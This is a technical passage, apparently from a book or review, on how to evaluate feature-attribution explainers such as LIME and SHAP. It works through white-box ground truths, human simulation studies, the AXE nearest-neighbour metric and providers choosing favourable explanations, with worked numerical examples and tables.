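This quantity is the log odds, and the MIAS of each feature is again $w_jx_j$.

Gaussian naive Bayes describes each class by a mean and a spread for every feature, and assumes that the features are independent within a class. The probability of an instance within a class is then a product of one bell curve per feature, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

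$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\neg c\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(\neg c)} + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\frac{N(x_j\mid\mu_{c,j},\sigma_{c,j})}{N(x_j\mid\mu_{\neg c,j},\sigma_{\neg c,j})}.$$

Here $c$ is the class in question, $\neg c$ is the other class, and $N$ is the height of the bell curve. The MIAS of feature $j$ is its term in the sum. Suppose incomes on some scale average 2 among people who repay and 0 among people who don't, with a spread of 1 in both groups. An income of 2 then adds 2 to the log odds of repayment, and an income of 1 adds nothing because it is equally likely in both groups.

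The explainers have to explain the log odds as well, so Rahnama and colleagues gave them that function instead of the probability. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) adopts the same rule, because otherwise a comparison would confuse differences in what is explained with differences in explanation quality. However, people usually see the probability, which this ground truth doesn't cover.

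### Results on 40 datasets

Rahnama and colleagues used 20 public datasets for linear regression and 20 for the two classifiers. They tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other records and averages the change in output. For each test instance, they ranked the features by absolute score and calculated the rank correlation with MIAS. They expected a good explainer to average above 0.7, and certainly no less than 0.5.

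The table shows their overall averages. It also splits the classification datasets into six that have only numerical features and fourteen that include categorical ones, such as occupation:

| Model and datasets | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, all 20 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, all 20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| – numerical only (6) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
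| – some categorical (14) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes, all 20 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| – numerical only (6) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| – some categorical (14) | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

LIME and SHAP had average correlations above 0.7 on every regression dataset, but on the classifiers they often did no better than a random ranking. The differences between the three explainers on the classifiers weren't statistically significant. The averages also hid large differences between instances. On one dataset of census records, LIME's correlations for logistic regression ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest.

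Rahnama and colleagues looked for factors that affected accuracy:

- More categorical features went with lower accuracy for all three explainers on both classifiers.
- More numerical features went with higher accuracy for LIME on logistic regression in the real datasets, but with lower accuracy in synthetic ones.
- More pairs of strongly correlated features went with higher accuracy for LIME and SHAP on both classifiers, although earlier researchers had warned of the opposite.
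- Explanations of naive Bayes were better when the model itself predicted well. For logistic regression, this held in synthetic data but was reversed in real data.
- Rescaling the features in a different way put SHAP ahead of LIME on logistic regression, though it barely changed how well the models predicted.
- On the classifiers, larger samples helped LIME and SHAP up to 5,000 altered copies per explanation. At 7,000, accuracy fell sharply on two datasets.

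Most of these trends come from comparing 20 datasets that differ in many ways at once, so they are weak evidence about causes. Rahnama and colleagues also ran deletion and preservation tests, which often ranked a different explainer first. For logistic regression, permutation importance did best on both tests, while LIME had the highest average agreement with MIAS.

They suggest two reasons for the failures on classifiers. LIME and SHAP fit linear models to probabilities, and classifiers may have more complex decision boundaries than linear regression. Neither reason applies to logistic regression in this experiment, because the explainers received the log odds, which are a linear function of the features, like the output of linear regression. LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they couldn't distinguish the two kinds of model. Their different results must come from the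 data, the answer key or how the calculation was run.

### Three answer keys for one linear model

Take the model $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ and the instance (1, 3), and suppose the features average 0 and 3 in the data. Researchers have used at least three sets of "true" scores for a model like this:

| Answer key | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | Change in output per unit of the feature |
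| Weight times value (MIAS) | 2 | −3 | Contribution compared with a value of zero |
| Weight times distance from the average (SHAP) | 2 | 0 | Contribution compared with the average |

OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, uses the model's weights as the answer key. All three rows are correct, but MIAS ranks the second feature higher and SHAP ranks the first higher. If we graded an exact SHAP calculation against MIAS, its rank correlation would be −1, the worst possible. In OpenXAI's tests, SmoothGrad came closer to the answer key than LIME or SHAP, as one would expect, because a linear model's gradient is its weights.

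In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, an earlier version of the study, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) anticipate the objection that many different sets of scores add up to the same output. They reply that theirs is "the *only* decomposition that the model uses" to produce the log odds. This is true only for a particular way of writing the formula. Suppose a model adds 0.1 for every degree Celsius, so that 20 °C has a MIAS of 2. If we rewrite the model for Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 °F, the weight is 0.056 and the MIAS is 3.8. The constant $w_0$ falls by 1.8, so every prediction stays the same. The SHAP score doesn't change, because the average temperature is converted to Fahrenheit too.

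MIAS also has a baseline. For linear and logistic regression, it is a feature value of zero. For naive Bayes, it is any value equally likely in both classes.

So this kind of test only partly solves the blame problem. A bad score can't be the model's fault, since the answer key comes from the model's own formula, but the test still assumes that the explainer and the key define a contribution in the same way. If they don't, even an explainer that makes no mistakes can score badly.

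Rawal and colleagues object to the weights for another reason. The weights are the same for every instance, so a test based on them always favors an explanation that never changes, whereas a local explanation should be able to vary with the instance. Akhavan Rahnama makes the same complaint about OpenXAI. MIAS meets this objection because $w_jx_j$ varies with the feature's value. However, the objection does not hold for an explainer meant to report the rate of change, which is constant in a linear model and so should be the same for every instance.

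Rawal and colleagues also criticize common measures of agreement as too coarse. If a model's two weights are 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation that gives both features positive scores and scores the first higher counts as perfect agreement, and it still would if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01. Rank correlation with MIAS has the same problem, because it ignores how far apart the scores are.

### How much of the failure comes from the definition

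Rahnama and colleagues normally standardised numerical features, shifting and scaling each one to have an average of zero. This makes the second and third rows of the table above identical, so for logistic regression MIAS and exact SHAP values agree on numerical features. They disagree on categorical features, which were converted into one column per category, containing 1 for records in that category and 0 for the rest. The average of each column is therefore the category's share of the data, not zero.

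LIME uses yet another definition. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed its default version for tables, which divides each feature's range into bins and scores the feature by how much it matters that the instance is in its bin. They proved that for a linear function and a large sample, the scores are proportional to the weights and depend on the instance only through its bins. In effect, LIME multiplies each feature's weight by the gap between the feature's average in the instance's bin and its average in the other bins. For a column of ones and zeros, that gap is 1 if the instance's value is one and −1 if it is zero.

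Suppose that 50 per cent of loan applicants own their home, 30 per cent rent and 20 per cent have other arrangements, and that a logistic regression gives these columns weights of 1, −1 and −2. An applicant who rents gets these scores:

| Column | MIAS | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Rents | −1 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Other | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

MIAS, SHAP and LIME each calculate their scores correctly, but MIAS gives zero to every category the applicant doesn't belong to. SHAP and LIME score those columns too, because not owning a home lowers the output compared with people who own one.

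The effect on rank correlations can be large. With ten categorical features of ten categories each, MIAS gives 90 of the 100 columns a score of zero. An explainer that gives those 90 columns different nonzero scores can't reach a correlation above about 0.52, however well it ranks the rest. LIME's score for a column depends only on the size of its weight, not on whether the column is on or off. If large weights are no more common among columns that are on than among those that are off, LIME's expected correlation with MIAS is about 0.02, close to its average of 0.01 on the fourteen datasets with categorical features.

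The 2021 version of the study used the same 20 classification datasets. For logistic regression, permutation importance had exactly the same results in both versions on the six numerical datasets. Its results on the other fourteen all changed, and their average fell from 0.48 to 0.03. The handling of categorical features probably changed between the versions, and this affected the results far more than the choice of explainer did.

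The definition can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Haberman, one of the numerical datasets, has only three features, so Kernel SHAP needs just eight subsets for an exact answer. With standardised features, that answer should match MIAS, but Kernel SHAP's average correlation with MIAS was 0.46.

Permutation importance raises a similar problem. As the study defines it, its score for a linear function is

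$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(f(x \text{ with } x_{k,j}) - f(x)\big) = w_j(\mu_j - x_j),$$

where $x_{k,j}$ is the value of feature $j$ in record $k$ and $\mu_j$ is its average. This is the SHAP score with its sign reversed. Rahnama and colleagues ignored signs in their ranking, so the two explainers should have tied on linear regression. Instead they averaged 0.68 and 0.92, and on a dataset of earthquakes they scored −0.11 and 0.85. Rahnama and colleagues take the gap as evidence that additive explanations have an advantage, but on a linear function both methods are additive. The gap more likely comes from how they ran the methods. A later paper by three of them describes a version of permutation importance that averages the sizes of the changes. If they used that version here, even a feature at its average value would get a positive score.

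So the results for logistic regression are poor evidence that LIME and SHAP can't explain it. Much of the failure with categorical features probably comes from the definition, and some of the rest seems to come from the calculation. Naive Bayes is harder to judge. Its terms are usually curved, and standardising the features doesn't make the terms average zero, so MIAS and SHAP can differ even on numerical data.

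### Additive models with interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, try to remove these differences in definition before grading the explanations. They convert LIME's coefficients back to the original scale and multiply them by the feature values. They also add back the average contribution that SHAP subtracts.

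They also allow interaction terms, which involve several features. A term such as height times side squared in the courier's price has no single correct division between the two features. Their algorithm, MatchEffects, avoids dividing it. It links each term in the model to the scores that share a feature with it, finds the connected groups, and compares the total of the terms with the total of the scores in each group. In the courier example, it would check the score for weight against 2 dollars and the sum of the scores for height and side against 1 dollar. The Shapley value and integrated gradients would both pass, although they divide the dollar differently.

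This is a fair way to handle an ambiguous division, but it makes the test more lenient, because an explainer could give the whole dollar to the height and still pass. If terms overlap in a chain, with one joining features 1 and 2, the next joining 2 and 3, and so on, all the features end up in one group. The test then checks only whether the scores add up to the right total. Carmichael and Scheirer required the models they trained to have more than one group.

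On 2,000 artificial formulas, every explainer tended to get worse as the number of features, the number of interactions or the number of features per interaction increased. SHAP did best. They then trained models on real data about house prices, criminal defendants and home loans. One kind was a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves, and the other added up the outputs of small neural networks. The errors below are cosine distances, which measure the angle between two lists of scores, and zero is perfect:

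| Data and model | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 | 0.001 |
| House prices, neural networks | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Defendants, GAM | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 | 0.000 |
| Defendants, neural networks | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 | 0.001 |
| Home loans, GAM | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 | 0.003 |
| Home loans, neural networks | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 | 0.001 |

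MAPLE is another method that fits local linear models, and partial dependence averages the model's output over the data with one feature held fixed. The researchers were surprised that SHAPR, which estimates the conditional version of Shapley values, did much worse than SHAP on the house prices. But conditional values also credit correlated features, while the ground truth here credits only features in the model's own terms.

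SHAP's near-perfect results support the view that its failures against MIAS came partly from a difference in definition. But the correction also helps SHAP directly, because Carmichael and Scheirer add back the average of the true contributions, which they take from the answer key. If two terms average 100 and 50 and hardly vary, an explainer that returned only zeros would get 100 and 50 after the correction and look almost perfect. Subtracting the averages from the true contributions instead would remove the difference in definition without giving SHAP this advantage.

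### Ranking models and decision paths

Search engines and music services use ranking models, which score each document or song for how well it matches a query. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues trained one that adds up the outputs of 100 small neural networks, each of which sees a single feature. They used each network's output as the true attribution score for its feature. They then compared the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP with the true ranking, using a measure that gives most weight to the top. Both methods scored between 0.18 and 0.22, about the same as random attributions.

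For documents the model had ranked second, the study listed the ten features that most often appeared near the top of each explainer's scores. LIME's list and SHAP's list shared six features with each other and none with the answer key. The two are unlikely to have made the same mistakes by chance. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the small network for a feature can return a large number for every document. That feature would then rank high in the key but get a low SHAP score, because SHAP measures only how the output differs from the average. Versions of LIME that sampled closer to the document did overlap with the key, so the key wasn't arbitrary.

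Most ranking models can't be separated into parts so easily. LambdaMART, a widely used one, combines hundreds of decision trees. In *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström counted how often each feature appeared in the tests a document passed through. This is similar to how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues listed the pixels on a decision tree's path. On three datasets, the rank correlation between these counts and the explanation scores was 0.45 to 0.57 for SHAP, 0.51 to 0.58 for permutation importance and 0.26 to 0.52 for LIME, compared with about zero for random scores.

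These correlations show that the explainers roughly identify which features the trees use. But counting how often a feature appears doesn't measure how much it contributes, because one feature can appear in ten tests that barely change the score while another appears in a single test that changes it a lot. No explainer came first on every measure and dataset in the study. Random scores did worst on one measure, fidelity, for two of the datasets. The researchers were surprised because they read this result as the best, having defined fidelity as a mean squared error but treated large values as good.

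### The choice of similarity measure

Even when researchers agree on the ground truth, they must choose how to measure an explanation's closeness to it. Rahnama and colleagues illustrate this with true scores of (0.32, 0.20, 0.42) and two explanations, (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12). They say that the first explanation is closer by rank correlation and the second by Euclidean and cosine similarity. Akhavan Rahnama repeats the example.

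The example doesn't show this, because all three measures favour the first explanation. Its rank correlation is 1 and its cosine similarity is 0.99, compared with −1 and about 0.82 for the second. Its Euclidean distance from the truth is 0.18, compared with 0.33. The 0.179 published as its Euclidean "similarity" is this distance, so lower is better.

Different numbers do produce a disagreement. Suppose the true scores are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2):

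| Explanation | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 5.55 |
| (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The first explanation has the right order and proportions, but every score is ten times too large. The second has scores close to the right size but puts the last two features in the wrong order. Someone who wants to know which feature mattered most would prefer the first, and someone itemising an insurance premium would prefer the second.

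This affected the results on real data. For logistic regression, LIME had the best average on rank correlation, permutation importance on cosine similarity and SHAP on Euclidean similarity. Rahnama and colleagues recommend rank correlation for tabular data, because people usually see features as a ranked list. They acknowledge that it can be misleading when a dataset has many unimportant features, since the order of those features is nearly random but counts as much as the order of the important ones.

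Ignoring signs can also hide errors, such as telling an applicant that her income hurt her application when it helped. On linear regression, SHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.92 with MIAS but a cosine similarity of only 0.075. The ranking used only the sizes of the scores. Since the sizes mostly agreed, the signs must often have differed for the cosine similarity to be so low.

### From simple models to complex ones

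Rahnama and colleagues call their test a sanity check. Like Yang and Kim, they think an explainer that fails an easy test is very unlikely to pass a harder one, though they accept that one that passes the easy test may still fail the harder one.

Passing a test on one readable model is little evidence that an explainer works on other models. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME behaves sensibly on linear functions, but found that it can produce misleading artefacts on decision trees, which people can also read. Linear models also have no interactions, which cause much of the disagreement between explainers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that when the true relationship includes an interaction, a tree and a linear model that predict equally well have different attributions, and more data doesn't remove the difference. A bank therefore couldn't replace its complex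 model with a linear one that predicts equally well and assume that the explanations carry over.

Again, how much we can learn from a failure depends on its cause. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that ordinary neural networks have more and larger interactions than their test models, and the explainers they tested got worse as interactions increased. But a failure caused by the answer key, or by data with one column per category, is not evidence of how the explainer would do on photographs.

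More complex models also aren't always harder for an explainer. In Carmichael and Scheirer's results, LIME's error on home loans was 0.949 for the GAM and 0.193 for the neural networks. Someone who had tested LIME only on the GAM would have rejected it for the networks too, even though its explanations of the networks were much closer to the ground truth.

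## Can an explanation be judged by how well it predicts the model?

Explanations of readable models can be checked against the models themselves, but few people need explanations of models they can already read. Some researchers therefore test whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. For example, a loan officer who learns that the old form raises the model's output should be better at guessing the output for the next applicant. This test doesn't require defining a feature's true contribution, because researchers can check the guesses against the model's outputs.

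### Asking people to predict the model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two versions of the test. In forward simulation, which Akhavan Rahnama calls model replay, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation reveals the model's prediction. LIME's explanations can include the predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of a test input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. They also measured how well people predicted the model after seeing the same examples without explanations. Their 32 participants, all undergraduates, made more than 2,100 predictions.

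For a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's output by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. For a model that classified film reviews, it raised accuracy by one point. None of the other eight combinations of method and dataset gave a clear improvement. The 11-point gain is only moderately strong evidence, because ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result this striking about 13 per cent of the time even if no method had any effect.

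Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out another weakness. Participants in such studies predict without explanations first and with them afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Colin and colleagues gave different people different explanations instead, and recruited 1,150 participants for three image tasks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its output for seven new images without any heat maps. The usefulness of an explainer is

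$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}.$$

One network told huskies from wolves by the background, one sorted leaves into two plant families, and one often confused two species of fox:

| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
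| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Several explainers helped on the first two tasks, but none helped with the foxes. Explainers that scored higher on a deletion test weren't more useful, and if anything were slightly less so. Colin and colleagues think the heat maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of the image the network used, but not what it detected there. If a map highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know which ear shape the network associates with which species. An attribution can therefore be correct without helping anyone predict the model.

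Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this more directly by controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people wiggly curves and said that an AI had sorted them into two classes. In fact there was no AI. Each curve contained either an added peak or an added valley at a random place, and that alone determined its class. A heat map marked the right stretch of the curve, or a stretch shifted sideways so that only part of it was right. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants classified 20 more:

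| Overlap with the correct stretch | Average accuracy | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Less correct explanations made people worse at predicting, but the difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, and 70 and 55 did not differ meaningfully. A test like this can detect a bad explanation but may not rank two mediocre ones.

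Even with perfectly correct heat maps, many participants scored close to chance. Among the 23 who got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, nine described the wrong rule and two described none. Baer and colleagues warn that such patterns are hard to put into words, so some of these people may have understood more than they could say. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

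### What people already know

If a loan model is right 90 per cent of the time, an experienced loan officer could predict its output without using the explanation, by guessing who will repay. Akhavan Rahnama objects that we can't measure how much of people's success comes from what they already know. He also sees the blame problem here, because people may do badly when they misunderstand the data, even if the explanation is good.

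Hase and Bansal dealt with prior knowledge by choosing test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Colin and colleagues did the same for the huskies and the foxes. With two classes, someone who always guesses the true answer then predicts the model's output correctly only half the time. But this doesn't help if people tend to make the same mistakes as the model.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this when they used large language models in place of people. They gave the language models a description of the task and the class names, but no information about the classifier they were supposed to predict. On several datasets, the language models still matched the classifier's output more than 70 per cent of the time, although the classifier was wrong half the time. They must therefore have matched at least 40 per cent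 of its mistakes. Explanations usually improved their predictions only slightly.

Hiding the class names caused a different problem. The most successful "explanation" then just named the predicted class, which helped because it revealed what "Class 1" stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation like this as a control, and using more cases where the classifier is wrong.

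Baer and colleagues avoided prior knowledge by using curves that nobody had expectations about. However, people often need their own knowledge to use an explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish between predicting the model, knowing the right answer and noticing when the model is wrong. They argue from a causal model that, without knowledge of the task, explanations can help people with the first but not the other two. If an explanation shows that the old form raised an applicant's score, a loan officer can use it to predict the next score. To suspect a mistake, the officer also has to know that the version of a form doesn't affect whether people repay their loans.

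### AXE, or nearest neighbours in place of people

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, the 2025 paper with the diabetic patient, replaces the person with a simple algorithm. Rawal and colleagues call it AXE, for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation". It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers about tables of data, and works like this:

1. Take one instance and the $n$ features with the largest scores in its explanation, ignoring signs.
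2. Find the $k$ records in the dataset that are closest to the instance on those features alone.
3. Look up the model's outputs for these neighbours and use them to predict its output for the instance.
4. Repeat this for every instance, each with its own top features.

The score is the share of instances for which the prediction is right:

$$\text{AXE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = f(x_i)\big],$$

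where $N$ is the number of instances and $\hat{y}_i$ is the neighbours' prediction. Any implementation has to leave the instance out of its own neighbours, which the published algorithm doesn't mention. Otherwise, with $k = 1$, nearly every explanation would get a perfect score.

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to satisfy three principles:

- Local contextualization: when the instance changes, the test should not always favour the same explanation.
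- Model relativism: when the model changes, the test should not always favour the same explanation.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on what the model does off the data manifold, the region where real data lie.

Tests that use a linear model's weights as the ground truth violate the first principle, and tests that use boxes drawn around objects violate the second. Removal tests and the prediction gaps PGI and PGU violate the third, because they run the model on altered inputs. AXE uses only the model's outputs for real records.

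Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with data in four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model returns 1 if $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the instance is (2, 2). If an explanation names $x_1$, the neighbours have $x_1$ close to 2, so they come from the clusters at (2, 2) and (2, −2). The model always returns 1 there, so the neighbours predict the output correctly. If an explanation names $x_2$, the neighbours come from the clusters at (2, 2) and (−2, 2). The model returns 1 for about half of them, so they predict no better than chance. AXE scores the correct explanation higher for every $k$ up to 10,000, whereas PGI does so only with the right amount of noise.

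For the diabetic patient, the paper uses the top four features and five neighbours. SHAP scores 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4, and the paper concludes that SHAP is the most useful of the four. But each score is the fraction of the five neighbours that the network also classified as diabetic, so SHAP beat integrated gradients by one neighbour. A majority vote would have matched the network's prediction for SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME. The scores also don't show whether the patient's BMI counted for or against the diagnosis, because AXE ignores the signs of the attributions.

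They then compared AXE with eight earlier metrics on four datasets about credit, income and crime, using seven explainers, one of which returned random scores. They report that none of the earlier metrics reliably distinguished the random explainer from the real ones, and that PGI and PGU ranked it particularly high. AXE gave broadly similar results for different numbers of neighbours. Detecting random scores is a good sign, but it doesn't show that a metric ranks the real explainers correctly. The plots put every metric on a common scale, so they don't show how large the differences in AXE were.

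AXE's most impressive result came from tests on discriminatory models built to fool LIME or SHAP. In all ten tests, explanations that named the feature the model actually used scored at least 0.95, and no other group of explanations averaged more than 0.80. AXE could detect the false explanations because the features they named predicted the model's decisions poorly.

### Copies, combinations and signs

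Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data, and the model uses only $x_1$. The records closest to an instance on $x_1$ are then also the closest on $x_2$, so an explanation that attributes the prediction to $x_2$ gets the same AXE score as one that attributes it to $x_1$, although the model does not use $x_2$.

A feature that the model ignores can even score higher than one it uses. The weighbridge model subtracts a lorry's empty weight from its loaded weight to check whether the load is over the limit. Suppose the records also contain the load declared by the driver, which has always been accurate, and the model doesn't use it. The declared load alone predicts every decision, but the loaded weight alone doesn't, because a heavy lorry with a small load can weigh the same as a light lorry with a large one. If loads and empty weights are independent and normally distributed with the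 same spread, and the limit is the average load, the loaded weight predicts only about 75 per cent of the decisions. With $n = 1$, AXE therefore gives a higher score to the explanation that names the unused feature. An engineer who believed that explanation would wrongly expect that a driver could fool the model by declaring a false load.

AXE can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the model in the four-cluster data instead returns 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign. Neighbours chosen by either feature alone now split evenly between 1 and 0. With $n = 1$, both features score about 0.5, the same as a column of random numbers.

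Rawal and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every $n$ and combining the results, which partly solves this. With $x_1$, $x_2$ and one column of random numbers, a ranking that puts the two relevant features first scores about 0.5, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.83. A ranking that puts the random column first averages 0.67, the same as one that puts $x_1$ first and the random column second, so AXE gives no credit for finding only one of the two features.

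Because AXE uses only the order of the features, it can't distinguish an explanation in which income helped an applicant from one in which income hurt her. It also rates the attributions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.99, 0.01) equally. Rawal and colleagues call it absurd when metrics based on a linear model's weights can't tell such cases apart, but AXE has the same limitation when it compares explanations.

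An explainer designed to do well on AXE could exploit the fact that it may choose different features for each instance. Suppose a dataset has ten columns of random numbers, and the model returns each answer half of the time. For any one instance, the majority of the five nearest neighbours on a random column has an even chance of matching the model's output. The chance that at least one of the ten columns gives a match is

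$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^{10} \approx 0.999.$$

An explainer that picked a matching column each time would get an almost perfect score with $n = 1$ without ever naming a relevant feature. Colin and colleagues removed the heat maps before testing people, partly so that the explanations couldn't reveal the answer in this way. AXE, by contrast, uses the explanation of the instance it is trying to predict.

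### Which inputs should count?

In their January 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues apply AXE to a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways. They now use a stricter version of model relativism, in which a good test should favour different explanations for two models in the set if they use different mechanisms.

AXE can't always distinguish two models, because it uses only their outputs for the records. If one model uses $x_1$ and another uses its copy, $x_2$, in the same way, they return the same output for every record, so AXE gives any explanation the same score for both. The follow-up correctly says that AXE can distinguish models that make different predictions, but explanations are most needed when the predictions are the same.

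A better algorithm could not fix this. The two models' outputs differ only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, which never happens in the data. On-manifold evaluation requires a test to ignore such inputs, while the stronger version of model relativism requires it to account for how the models behave on them. For these two models, no test based only on their outputs can meet both requirements.

Rawal and colleagues justify on-manifold evaluation by arguing that an explanation of what a model does at one point should not depend on what the model does at another. But AXE's neighbours are also other points, and they can be far away. In the four-cluster example, about half of the neighbours chosen by their $x_1$ values come from the cluster at (2, −2), which is much further from the instance than the slightly changed points PGI often uses. Both methods therefore rely on other points, and the principle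 doesn't justify treating real but distant points as better evidence than nearby artificial ones.

With enough data, the average output of the neighbours in AXE approaches $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$, where $S$ is the set of top features and $v_{\text{cond}}$ is the conditional value function from the dispute over whether SHAP should be true to the model or true to the data. AXE therefore takes the "true to the data" approach, and it credits copies and stand-ins for the same reason that conditional Shapley values do. Rawal and colleagues object that PGI favours explainers that share its assumptions, but this objection also applies to AXE.

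On-manifold evaluation is often reasonable, but it isn't neutral. What a model does with impossible inputs may be irrelevant to a bank that wants to forecast next month's approvals, and a test that ignores those inputs is harder to manipulate through them. But Janzing and colleagues would say that finding out what a feature does means changing it and leaving the others alone, even if the resulting input is unlike anything in the data.

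Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of AXE yet, and the follow-up doesn't change the algorithm. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) lets evaluators choose the inputs. It recommends that they first specify which inputs an explanation is meant to cover, and then check its predictions on inputs that weren't used to fit it. It also recommends reporting impossible inputs separately from unusual ones. The method applies to explainers like LIME, whose linear model makes its own predictions, so it tests the signs and sizes of the scores as well as their order.

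People can also be tested on inputs outside the data. If a loan model relies on which form an applicant used, and well-paid customers have always used the old form, someone who thinks the model relies on income will predict its past decisions about as well as someone who knows it relies on the form. Counterfactual simulation can distinguish the two by having them predict the model's decision for a low earner who applies on the old form. Running the model on such an application gives the right answer.

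## Who can check an explanation given by a party with an interest in it?

A loan officer can run the bank's model on a made-up application, but a refused applicant usually can't. The applicant depends on what the bank tells her, and the bank would prefer that she didn't contest the refusal.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it wants the most informative explanations it can get. A bank or a university defending a rejection wants explanations that nobody can use against it. Human experts may have the same motive, but an expert who keeps giving bad explanations loses people's trust. This check may not work on a bank, because a refused applicant may deal with it only once.

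Bordt and colleagues start from the lack of a ground truth for explanations. An explainer can name only features in the data, so if smoking caused a disease and the records include age but not smoking, it may name age. A complicated model's output can also be divided among the recorded features in more than one way. Researchers who can't decide between two attributions can publish both, but a provider with an interest in the explanation, such as a bank, can choose whichever plausible one suits it, and the recipient can't show that the choice was wrong.

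They identify several choices that a provider can make:

- **The explainer.** For one person in a dataset about incomes, SHAP gave a high score to the first feature, while a method based on DiCE, which searches for changes that would reverse a decision, ranked the ninth highest.
- **The settings.** LIME's scores depend on how many altered copies it makes and how heavily it weights the closest ones.
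- **The reference data.** In a toy example with two groups of people, switching from one group's data to everyone's moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to the other.
- **The model.** A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions about diabetes, but had different SHAP scores for a patient on whom they agreed.

In the last case, unlike the others, the two models are different functions, so each set of scores may be correct for its own model. The bank still has some control over the explanation, because when several models predict equally well, it can choose the one whose explanations look best.

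A provider can also build a model that misleads some explainers. Rawal and colleagues report that AXE, their nearest-neighbour test, detected this every time. But a bank can influence its explanations without such deception.

### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose a lender gives points for income and for payment record, and accepts anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant gets 30 for income and 45 for her payment record, so she is 25 points short. To find the main reason, the lender compares her points with the average for some group:

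| Factor | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Payment record | 45 | 60 | 55 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on income and 15 behind on payment record, so payment record is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points behind on income and 10 behind on payment record, so income is the main reason. Both calculations are correct, because in an additive model like this one the gaps are the marginal Shapley values, with the comparison group as the baseline.

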